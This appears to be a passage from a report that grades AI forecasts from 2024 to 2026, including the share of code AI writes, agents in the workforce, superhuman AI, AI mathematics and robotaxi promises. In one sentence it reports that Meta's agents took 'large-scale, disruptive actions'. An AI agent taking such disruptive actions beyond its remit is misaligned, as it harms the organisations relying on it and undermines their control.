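The final deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore 10 September 2025. The twelve-month forecast cannot be proved wrong because it includes the word "may", although many people repeated it as a firm prediction.

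This forecast is about adoption, since the share of code AI writes depends on how many programmers let it write for them. Many people seem to have taken it as a claim about AI's effect on jobs. Amodei complained in September 2025 that they thought he was wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

### Which code?

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. There are at least five readings:

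- **Professional code worldwide.** AI writes 90% of the lines that programmers merge, meaning that they add them to a project's shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed them.
- **Every line anybody generates**, including hobby projects and code that people run once and delete.
- **Merged code at Anthropic.**
- **All code at Anthropic**, including experiments and scripts that nobody merges.
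- **Economically useful code.** AI is responsible for 90% of the finished software that people get.

The first reading fits the conversation best, because Froman's question was about jobs in general and Amodei spoke of "the code" without naming a company. His forecast holds up better under the Anthropic readings.

### At the deadline

In September 2025, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures from around that time are similar. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python code. They ran it on more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) by 160,097 developers and estimated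 that AI wrote 29% of functions in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) tested the more charitable reading of the forecast. Redwood, an AI safety research group, counted the kind of code that human employees might have written, probably measured by what they commit to the company's repositories. It left out code that models produce during their own training. Its evidence was Amodei's public statements, a claim by an Anthropic employee at a conference, and private conversations with other employees.

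Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic and about 90% on a minority of teams. With single-use scripts included, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but that is hard to measure. Redwood had no internal data, so the 50% is an informed guess, but it is the best estimate for that date, and Anthropic's later figures are compatible with it.

Amodei judged his forecast more favorably. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". News articles then reported the 90% figure as applying to the whole company. Redwood blamed Amodei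 more than the journalists, because he had not clearly corrected the record.

Redwood also tried to estimate the probability the forecast implied. If "three to six months" means a median of about four and a half months, Amodei was giving it roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months. Because the forecast missed, its Brier score is (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Redwood expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after he made it, between December 2025 and June 2026.

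### Inside Anthropic in 2026

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that AI had produced 100% of his code for over two months. He said the figure for the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as Roon also reported 100%. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide range was 70% to 90%. The engineers may well have described their own work correctly, but heavy users of a tool are a poor sample of a company, and Cherny was praising a product he leads.

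Soon afterwards Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but it was nearly a year old, which made it look less late than it was. He also called AI writing 90% of lines of code "a very weak criterion".

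*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. This is a more careful number than the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders had been citing, which, according to a footnote, included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. The true share of merged lines may have been close to 90% by May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

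Anthropic is also an unusually favourable place to test the forecast because it makes the tool and its staff can use new models before anyone else. Redwood suspected that Anthropic employees used AI as much as possible partly to learn how to get the most from it.

### Everybody else in 2026

Among the very large companies, Google comes closest to 90%. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that nobody has measured the industry as a whole.

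The best survey of programmers in general is JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). JetBrains, which sells programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July what share of their previous month's code AI agents had written completely. The average was about 47%. Developers wrote another 38% with some AI help and 27% without any. These averages add up to 112% because people chose ranges such as 21–40%. Scaled to total 100%, the agents' share is 42%, and all code written by agents or with AI help comes to only 76%.

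JetBrains averaged over developers, however, and those who use agents heavily probably produce more lines. The survey divides respondents into three groups, whose code is 84%, 40% and 10% agent-written. The first group is 31% of developers. If its members each produced five times as many lines as other developers, agents would write about 67% of all lines, and at twenty times as many, 79%. No plausible assumption about the averages brings the share to 90%, although a few extremely prolific users could push the real figure higher.

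GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, can measure what people do instead of asking them. It counts pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept before they are merged. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

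GitHub calls this a minimum because it counts only agents that it can detect. The count probably misses many pull requests made with agents. Agents' 110 million pull requests in September were about six times the number in March, which implies that pull requests without a detected agent rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. People are unlikely to have nearly doubled their unaided output in six months.

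Older projects have changed more slowly. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at a million repositories of critical open-source software. Agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026.

There is less evidence for March 2026, the forecast's first anniversary. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026) cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers that put AI's share of production code at 26.9% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure is second-hand, but it would have to be very wrong for the true share to be 90%.

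| Reading | September 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code worldwide | Miss, at roughly 20–30% | Miss, at roughly 27% | Still not true, at roughly 40–50% |
| Every line anybody generates | Unresolvable | Unresolvable, but plausible | Unresolvable, but probably true |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Miss, at about 50% | Not shown, at 70–90% | Probably a late hit, after more than 80% in May |
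| All code at Anthropic | Partial, somewhere above 70% | Late hit, on its leaders' estimates | Late hit |
| Economically useful code | Miss | Miss | Miss |

*Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, defended the version in the second row. Its writer had put the forecast in a calendar a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. A year later, the writer thought AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines, mostly because people were using it to make apps that nobody would have written before. But nobody counts the code that people generate and throw away.

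### Why the share of lines is a poor guide to productivity

Suppose that a programmer works eight hours a day and spends two of them typing code. The rest goes on design, meetings, testing and reading other people's work. AI takes over 90% of the typing and saves 1.8 hours, but the programmer needs an extra half hour to check what it wrote. The same work now takes 6.7 hours, so the gain in speed is

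$$\frac{8}{8 - 1.8 + 0.5} = \frac{8}{6.7} \approx 1.19$$

When AI writes 90% of the lines, the programmer gets 19% more done. Amodei gave a similar estimate, telling Patel that coding models were providing a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. On that estimate, the gain was barely noticeable around the time of the deadline.

The share can also rise without AI replacing any human typing. If a programmer still types 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of tests and small tools, AI's share is 90%. The gain depends on what those 900 lines are worth, and Redwood thought AI made it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Patel made a related point that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, write all of those instructions, but nobody treats that share as a measure of productivity.

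At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If up to 20% of that code did not come from Claude, that portion could be as much as 1.6 times an engineer's 2024 output. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

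Daniotti and colleagues found that AI had raised output by just 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced programmers, but only the experienced ones increased their output.

### Two studies of programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's head of technology told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the tools without limits, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

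Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order. The order had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use.

Some of the doubling had causes other than AI. To isolate AI's effect, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but two stricter methods gave smaller, statistically uncertain gains. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

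By the end, the company's own labels marked about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. This is the best evidence for Amodei's claim that the forecast also came true at some companies outside Anthropic, although it counts pull requests instead of lines and the share reached 90% about seven months late. The share is also a poor measure of how much AI increased output, which rose by about half.

As the extra code went through review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

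In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to measure that by following code through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

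| Output per developer | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

If a developer typed as much code as before while their total lines rose to 17.3 times the earlier number, AI's share would be 1 − 1/17.3, or 94%. That developer would pass Amodei's threshold and release 30% more software. If AI is credited only with those extra releases, it accounts for 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of all releases. This is why the last row of the grades above contains misses.

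Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, extra AI-written code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next step, so it waits in a queue. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports the same bottleneck in data from 718 companies, where reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after companies adopted agents.

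Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps but no rise in total use in the first three months after launch. They could not tell whether the new apps were worse or whether people hadn't found them.

The study's developer data covers only public projects, so it leaves out companies' internal software. The estimates for releases are also based on the minority of developers who had published releases before. Most of the tool adoption in the study took place in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the 30% figure may already be too low.

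### Did it fail, or was it roughly right?

The forecast failed under the definitions used for every other prediction in this report. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of "the code" by September 2025, but the real share among professional programmers was probably below a third, and even at Anthropic it was about half. A company that had stopped hiring programmers in the spring of 2025 because of the forecast would have been badly short of them that autumn. Amodei's claim that the forecast was "absolutely true" makes his record look worse, since he was grading his own forecast and had a product to sell.

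The other verdict is that somebody who took the forecast seriously and added a year would have been much better prepared than somebody who dismissed it. Only weeks before the March 2025 forecast, Claude was writing a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. Fifteen months after the forecast, it was writing more than 80%, and at one ordinary software company the AI share of pull requests had reached 90%. Amodei also said at the time that programmers would remain necessary, so companies still employing them doesn't count against his forecast.

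The two verdicts are compatible because one is about the forecast as worded and the other is about how useful it was. The forecast as worded was wrong, and only a narrower claim about Anthropic and similar companies came true, later than predicted.

GitHub's figures allow a rough estimate of when the forecast might come true for programmers in general. Agents' share of pull requests rose from 17% to 40% in six months, so the ratio of agents' pull requests to all others rose from about 0.20 to 0.67, a factor of 3.25. At a 90% share, the ratio would be 9. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 9 in about thirteen months, around October 2027, two years after Amodei's deadline. This estimate is based on only two data points and assumes that agents will spread through old, complicated software as quickly as they have through new projects. The results of He and colleagues give some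 reason to doubt that assumption, since AI raised output by 44% in the company's newer repositories and by a statistically uncertain 12% in the older ones.

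## Executives on agents, superhuman AI and discovery, 2024 to 2026

Amodei was one of several technology leaders who made dated predictions about AI's progress in 2024 and 2025. The others included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. OpenAI also published a forecast as a company. Only Amodei gave a percentage, so whether the other predictions held up depends more on how their wording is interpreted.

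### Agents in the workforce

On 6 January 2025 Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The first claim is about adoption and the second about effect, and both had a deadline at the end of 2025. Because Altman wrote "may", his prediction, like Amodei's twelve-month forecast, would not be strictly wrong if the events didn't happen in time.

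Marc Benioff of Salesforce went further and announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. The computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this happened. Programmers got useful agents such as Claude Code, but people in other jobs got nothing comparable. In one of Newport's examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

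The menu is a single example, but broader figures support Newport. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted about 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed had expected only about 4%. But help with so few tasks can't raise a company's total output much, and most of that help came from chatbots and assistants, not agents. Todd also sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

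The forecast was therefore wrong. Altman took a more favorable view in June 2025, when he wrote that the year had already seen "the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". That was true of programming, but agents can do such work without changing any company's output. In February, five weeks after the original forecast, he had also correctly predicted that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024, though this prediction is rarely quoted.

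GitHub's figures and the study by He and colleagues show that the forecast came true for software in 2026. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, summarises an Ars Technica report on Meta's abandoned plan to go "AI-native", which included cutting some teams by 60%. The company's agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". The digest also lists a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in the fields AI affects most. That would be a material change if agents caused it, but hiring of young people also falls for other reasons.

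### Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's state investment fund, that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably exist around the end of 2025. Morris (2024) noted in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that this was earlier than Musk's previous estimates.

Musk has made similar forecasts nearly every year. Several appear in the yearly collections of Jessica Taylor (jessicata on the online forum LessWrong), including the first, *2023 in AI predictions*. *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) covers a talk at Davos. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), a post by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, reports the latest forecast.

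| When Musk said it | What AI would be able to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, or discover new physics | Late 2026 |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 |
| 2025 | Be smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |

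In the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026, Musk moved his deadline back by 24 months. Someone who added a year to the date he gave in 2024, to allow for his optimism, would still have been too early.

The 2024 forecast was a miss. Taylor graded it "Mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a difficult contest for school students, but that same year ChatGPT Agent couldn't operate a drop-down menu. There is no single scale for ranking systems with such uneven abilities against "any one human".

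Musk's August 2026 wording is better in this respect. If AI is supposed to do "anything digital" better than people, one digital task at which people still win would prove him wrong. The late-2023 wording is much worse, because the "or" lets a grader choose whichever achievement is easiest.

### Code at Meta and programmers everywhere

In 2025, Zuckerberg made a narrower forecast. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own work on coding agents, and added, "I don't mean autocomplete". Taylor lists this adoption claim among those due in 2026.

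This forecast avoids most of the problems with Amodei's, since it names the projects, excludes tools that only finish a line of code and sets the threshold at half. It is probably true, given how much code AI was writing at Google and Anthropic by the spring of 2026. But Meta doesn't seem to have released the share for these projects, so only Meta can confirm it for now.

At a conference in Washington on 10 April 2025, Schmidt made a far bolder claim about programmers in general, predicting that "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers" within a year. He presented this as the belief of the whole industry. Straight Arrow News reported the talk in *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. This effect claim was clearly wrong. In the JetBrains survey, which began the month after his deadline, agents were still writing less than half of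 the average developer's code.

### World-class mathematicians and "very small" discoveries

In another forecast in July 2025, Schmidt said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would likely emerge within a year, and world-class AI programmers within one or two years. Marcus called the mathematics forecast "pure fantasy".

On 19 July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about which systems of polynomials can be reversed that had been open since 1939. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg's (2026) Fortune article, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In early October OpenAI released 372 papers of new results from an internal model, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed at length in *The Mathocalypse*.

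People would immediately call a young mathematician world-class for settling the Jacobian conjecture. But mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, and one famous result in July is weak evidence that AI mathematicians had "emerged". The October papers removed most of the doubt about the quantity and range of the work. Graded strictly, the prediction came true about three months late, though a generous grader would call it a hit. Either way, the prediction was much closer to the truth than "pure fantasy".

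Like Marcus, OpenAI underestimated progress, though by much less. In 2025 it said it expected AI "to be capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026 and "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. As worded, the 2026 forecast was correct, because larger discoveries also satisfy it, just as higher figures satisfy Gartner's "at least 30%". But the hundreds of research problems AI solved were not very small discoveries, and the significant discoveries OpenAI expected from 2028 arrived about two years early.

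One could defend "very small" on practical grounds, since Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 papers. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, by too little to be useful to engineers. He thinks critics who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics progresses, because new ideas usually become useful only after other people have understood them.

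Marcus raised a different objection in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He said OpenAI had not described its procedure or how often it failed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the method would work in fields where a computer can't check the answers. This is a good reason not to treat the papers as proof that general intelligence is near, but it doesn't affect whether the AI made discoveries.

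Altman's own prediction was more accurate than OpenAI's official statement. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", which is a fair description of what happened. It would also have been more useful to a university planning its research for 2026.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | Capability | End of 2025 | Miss |
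| Altman, January 2025: agents join the workforce and change companies' output | Adoption and effect | End of 2025 | Miss, then a late hit in software only |
| Schmidt, April 2025: AI replaces most programmers | Effect | April 2026 | Miss |
| Altman, June 2025: AI that produces novel insights | Capability | End of 2026 | Hit |
| Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians | Capability | July 2026 | Late hit, by about three months |
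| Zuckerberg, 2025: AI writes most code for certain Meta projects | Adoption | During 2026 | Unresolvable so far, probably true |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI capable of very small discoveries | Capability | End of 2026 | Hit, but far too modest |

### Taylor's collections

Seven famous statements are a poor sample, partly because people remember the extreme ones. Since 2023, Taylor has gathered a wider range of predictions, from executives, researchers and anonymous social media users, and each year she grades those whose deadlines have passed.

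Her 2025 collection grades eleven predictions about that year. One was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or mostly false. That is a hit rate of 9%, or 14% if the partly correct prediction counts as half. Eight of the nine failed predictions expected too much of AI. In the ninth, from 2023, Taylor herself doubted that language models would be able to solve a certain kind of word puzzle.

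The eight were wrong by very different amounts. One user predicted that an open model as good as OpenAI's o3, and small enough to run on a powerful workstation, would appear by the third quarter of 2025. DeepSeek released a comparable one in the fourth. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. That forecast has a Brier score of (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, but Todd dates the first AI solution of such a problem to September 2026, about nine months after McLau's deadline. Another user expected the Chinese agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, and it did not come close to doing so.

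Taylor warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. People who expect next year to be much like this year rarely post about it. A reader of her 2023 collection complained that it left out people who thought powerful AI was a long way off. Taylor replied that their view seemed like the default, so their statements didn't stand out to her, and she then added a few of them.

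This kind of selection can produce a large bias even if people's guesses are right on average. Imagine that many people guess next year's AI score on some test, that the real score turns out to be 40%, and that the guesses follow a bell curve around 40% with a standard deviation of ten points. If only those who expect at least 50% publish their guesses, the average published guess is

$$40 + 10 \times \frac{\phi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 40 + 10 \times 1.53 \approx 55$$

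where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the share of it to the left of a point. Every published guess is too high, although the whole group has no bias at all.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has the same weakness. By its own description, this anonymous website logs the "loudest" predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of twelve. The Olympiad gold medal prediction was a hit, and the four misses included the forecasts from Altman, Musk and Amodei. The 20% hit rate probably reflects which predictions get attention more than how well executives predict in general.

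### Gary Marcus's record

Marcus made the only fully correct prediction in Taylor's group of eleven. He had a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025.

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. He predicted with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". This described 2025 much better than Altman's or Benioff's predictions did, although programming was a larger exception than he allowed for. He also correctly predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year.

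A year later Marcus graded himself correct on 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions. The score is plausible but flattering, because in nine of the 17 he predicted that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) or the lack of American regulation. He published no score for his eight lower-confidence predictions, which included the riskier suggestions that AI companies' valuations might start to fall and that a large cyberattack might involve generative AI.

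Marcus's worst errors have been about money and progress. He doubted that OpenAI would manage another big funding round, but it raised one at a valuation above $150 billion, and he admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". The State of AI team made the same mistake about investment in humanoid robots. Marcus then predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble". By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Todd, and in August Amazon added two million Nvidia chips to an earlier order of one million. Marcus had written that valuations might rise before they fell, so he can still argue that his prediction was early.

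He did better on politics. He expected AI to become a campaign issue for the first time in the 2026 American midterm elections, and opposition to data centres did become a campaign issue.

Marcus's tasks are also getting harder to use as evidence. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet on five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). His later list of ten, made with Brundage, kept the coding task and added prize-winning novels and screenplays. In September 2026 Marcus counted "approximately zero" of the ten as solved.

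That count looks too low. A reader of Taylor's collection thought that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, could probably manage the 10,000 lines. Another task on Marcus's list is to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus himself suggested, in his remarks on OpenAI's October papers, that the system might have worked by "clever leveraging of Lean", a language for writing such proofs. But the list includes the words "reliably" and "arbitrary", so a strict grader could reject a task after one failure. Nobody appears to have run a formal test, and the bet could easily end in an argument about those two words.

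### Sales talk or inside knowledge

Marcus attributes Musk's errors to money, pointing out that they nearly always go in the direction that raises the share price and that journalists repeat new dates without checking old ones. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) makes a similar case about xAI. According to the Business Insider report it discusses, Musk suggested the company might achieve artificial general intelligence as early as 2026 and told staff it could raise $20–30 billion a year. Fortune (2025) had reported in March that academics were also disputing company leaders' claims about superhuman AI.

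There is some evidence against Altman too. In a June 2025 essay he wrote that "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". But in a September 2026 TIME interview quoted by Marcus, he said that a year earlier he "did not think we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence". He may have meant a decade by "close", but if not, he expressed more confidence in the essay than he had.

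The usual defence of executives is that they see models months before anyone else. The October mathematics papers came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so its staff knew things about AI in 2026 that outsiders could not. If early access affects executives' predictions more than salesmanship does, they should predict what AI will be able to do better than outsiders, but be no better at predicting what customers will do with it.

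The seven forecasts fit that pattern fairly well. Of the four capability claims, only Musk's was badly wrong. Both claims about effects on companies and workers failed. Schmidt's two forecasts are the clearest example, because he made them three months apart and gave each about a year to come true. He was nearly right that AI would match the best mathematicians, but completely wrong that it would replace most programmers.

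But inside knowledge can't explain all of it. Schmidt had left Google years before, and his mathematics forecast was much bolder than OpenAI's, although OpenAI was building the models. In 2025 a laboratory could test the models it had, but it could only guess what its 2026 models would do. Salesmanship alone doesn't easily explain OpenAI's caution either, since the company could easily have promised investors major discoveries, and the promise would have proved correct. Company statements may get more cautious review than interviews do.

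Todd compared many groups of forecasters and concluded that company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though only by a little. He corrects for this by reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

The correction works for Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians, which took about 15 months to come true instead of 12, but not for Amodei's forecast as applied to programmers in general, which was still far from true when 18 months ran out in September 2026. It is too early to test the correction on most of the other forecasts. It would give Altman's agents until January 2028 to change companies' output, Schmidt's AI programmers until April 2028 to replace human ones, and Musk's superhuman AI until April 2029 to arrive.

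## Deadlines for replacing workers: self-driving cars and radiologists

The deadline for Eric Schmidt's prediction that AI would replace most programmers passed only in April 2026, so his defenders can still say he was just early. Two older predictions about replacing workers have had much longer to come true. Car and ride-hailing companies promised driverless taxis by about 2020. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that AI would soon beat radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans.

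### What the car companies promised

In 2017 the industry, from carmakers to Uber, still expected self-driving cars to arrive by 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). The table lists seven well-known promises.

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Miss, still untrue more than eight years later |
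| Ford, August 2016 | Taxis without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service | 2021 | Miss; Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Miss, five years overdue |
| Waymo, November 2017 | Members of the public riding with nobody at the wheel within months | 2018 | Late hit, by about two years |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Miss; GM gave up in December 2024 |
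| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars, enough for a potential million trips a day | About 2022 | Miss; about 4,000 cars and 70,000 trips a day |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Miss; there were none |

The Jaguar announcement included the words "up to" and "potential", so Waymo could argue that it never promised either number.

Most of these self-driving car companies were wrong by years about their own products, even though people usually trust company leaders' forecasts because the leaders have early access to their own technology. The companies knew how well their cars drove in tests, but nobody knew how long the remaining problems would take to solve.

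Rodney Brooks, a retired MIT robotics professor and co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot, keeps a longer list of such promises from 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) lists 21, of which 12 had already missed their dates. By the start of 2026, 18 were overdue, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none had come true even late. Brooks defines "driverless" strictly, and a more lenient grader would probably count a few as having come true late.

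Musk replaced each failed date with a new one, as he did with superhuman AI. In July 2020 he predicted "level 5" autonomy, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, within the year. In December he predicted full autonomy in 2021. In October 2025 he said that Tesla's small taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year, but a month later the plan was to double the fleet of about 30. In July 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reported that all of Tesla's "driverless" taxis had a human driver on board or following in another car.

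### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the only company that runs driverless taxis on a large scale in America. Waymo (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the number in 2024. The research firm Sacra estimates that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and provided more than 500,000 trips a week in early November 2026. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with service and another 15 where the company plans to launch.

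Most of those trips are in California, which publishes the best data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider on board.

The business still loses a lot of money. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, although some of that loss comes from other ventures.

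*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wants to expand its fleet fivefold within 14 months. If the company succeeds, it will be about five years late in reaching the fleet size in the Jaguar announcement.

The original point of these promises was that cars would no longer need paid drivers. In San Francisco, where Waymo had about a quarter of the ride-hailing market by October 2025, the effect on drivers should be large enough to measure. So far the evidence is thin. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise in which Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. This before-and-after comparison can't separate Waymo's effect from other changes in the city, such as a fall in demand for rides.

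### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after somebody has shown that it works. Brooks promised to review the list every January until 2050, when he will be 95.

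Each prediction has one of three kinds of date, and a few combine the first two to make a window:

- NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before 2028.
- BY 2031 means that it will have happened by 2031.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050.

When a predicted date arrives, Brooks colours it green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. The colours show the direction of his errors, which most graders don't record, so readers can see how to correct for his bias.

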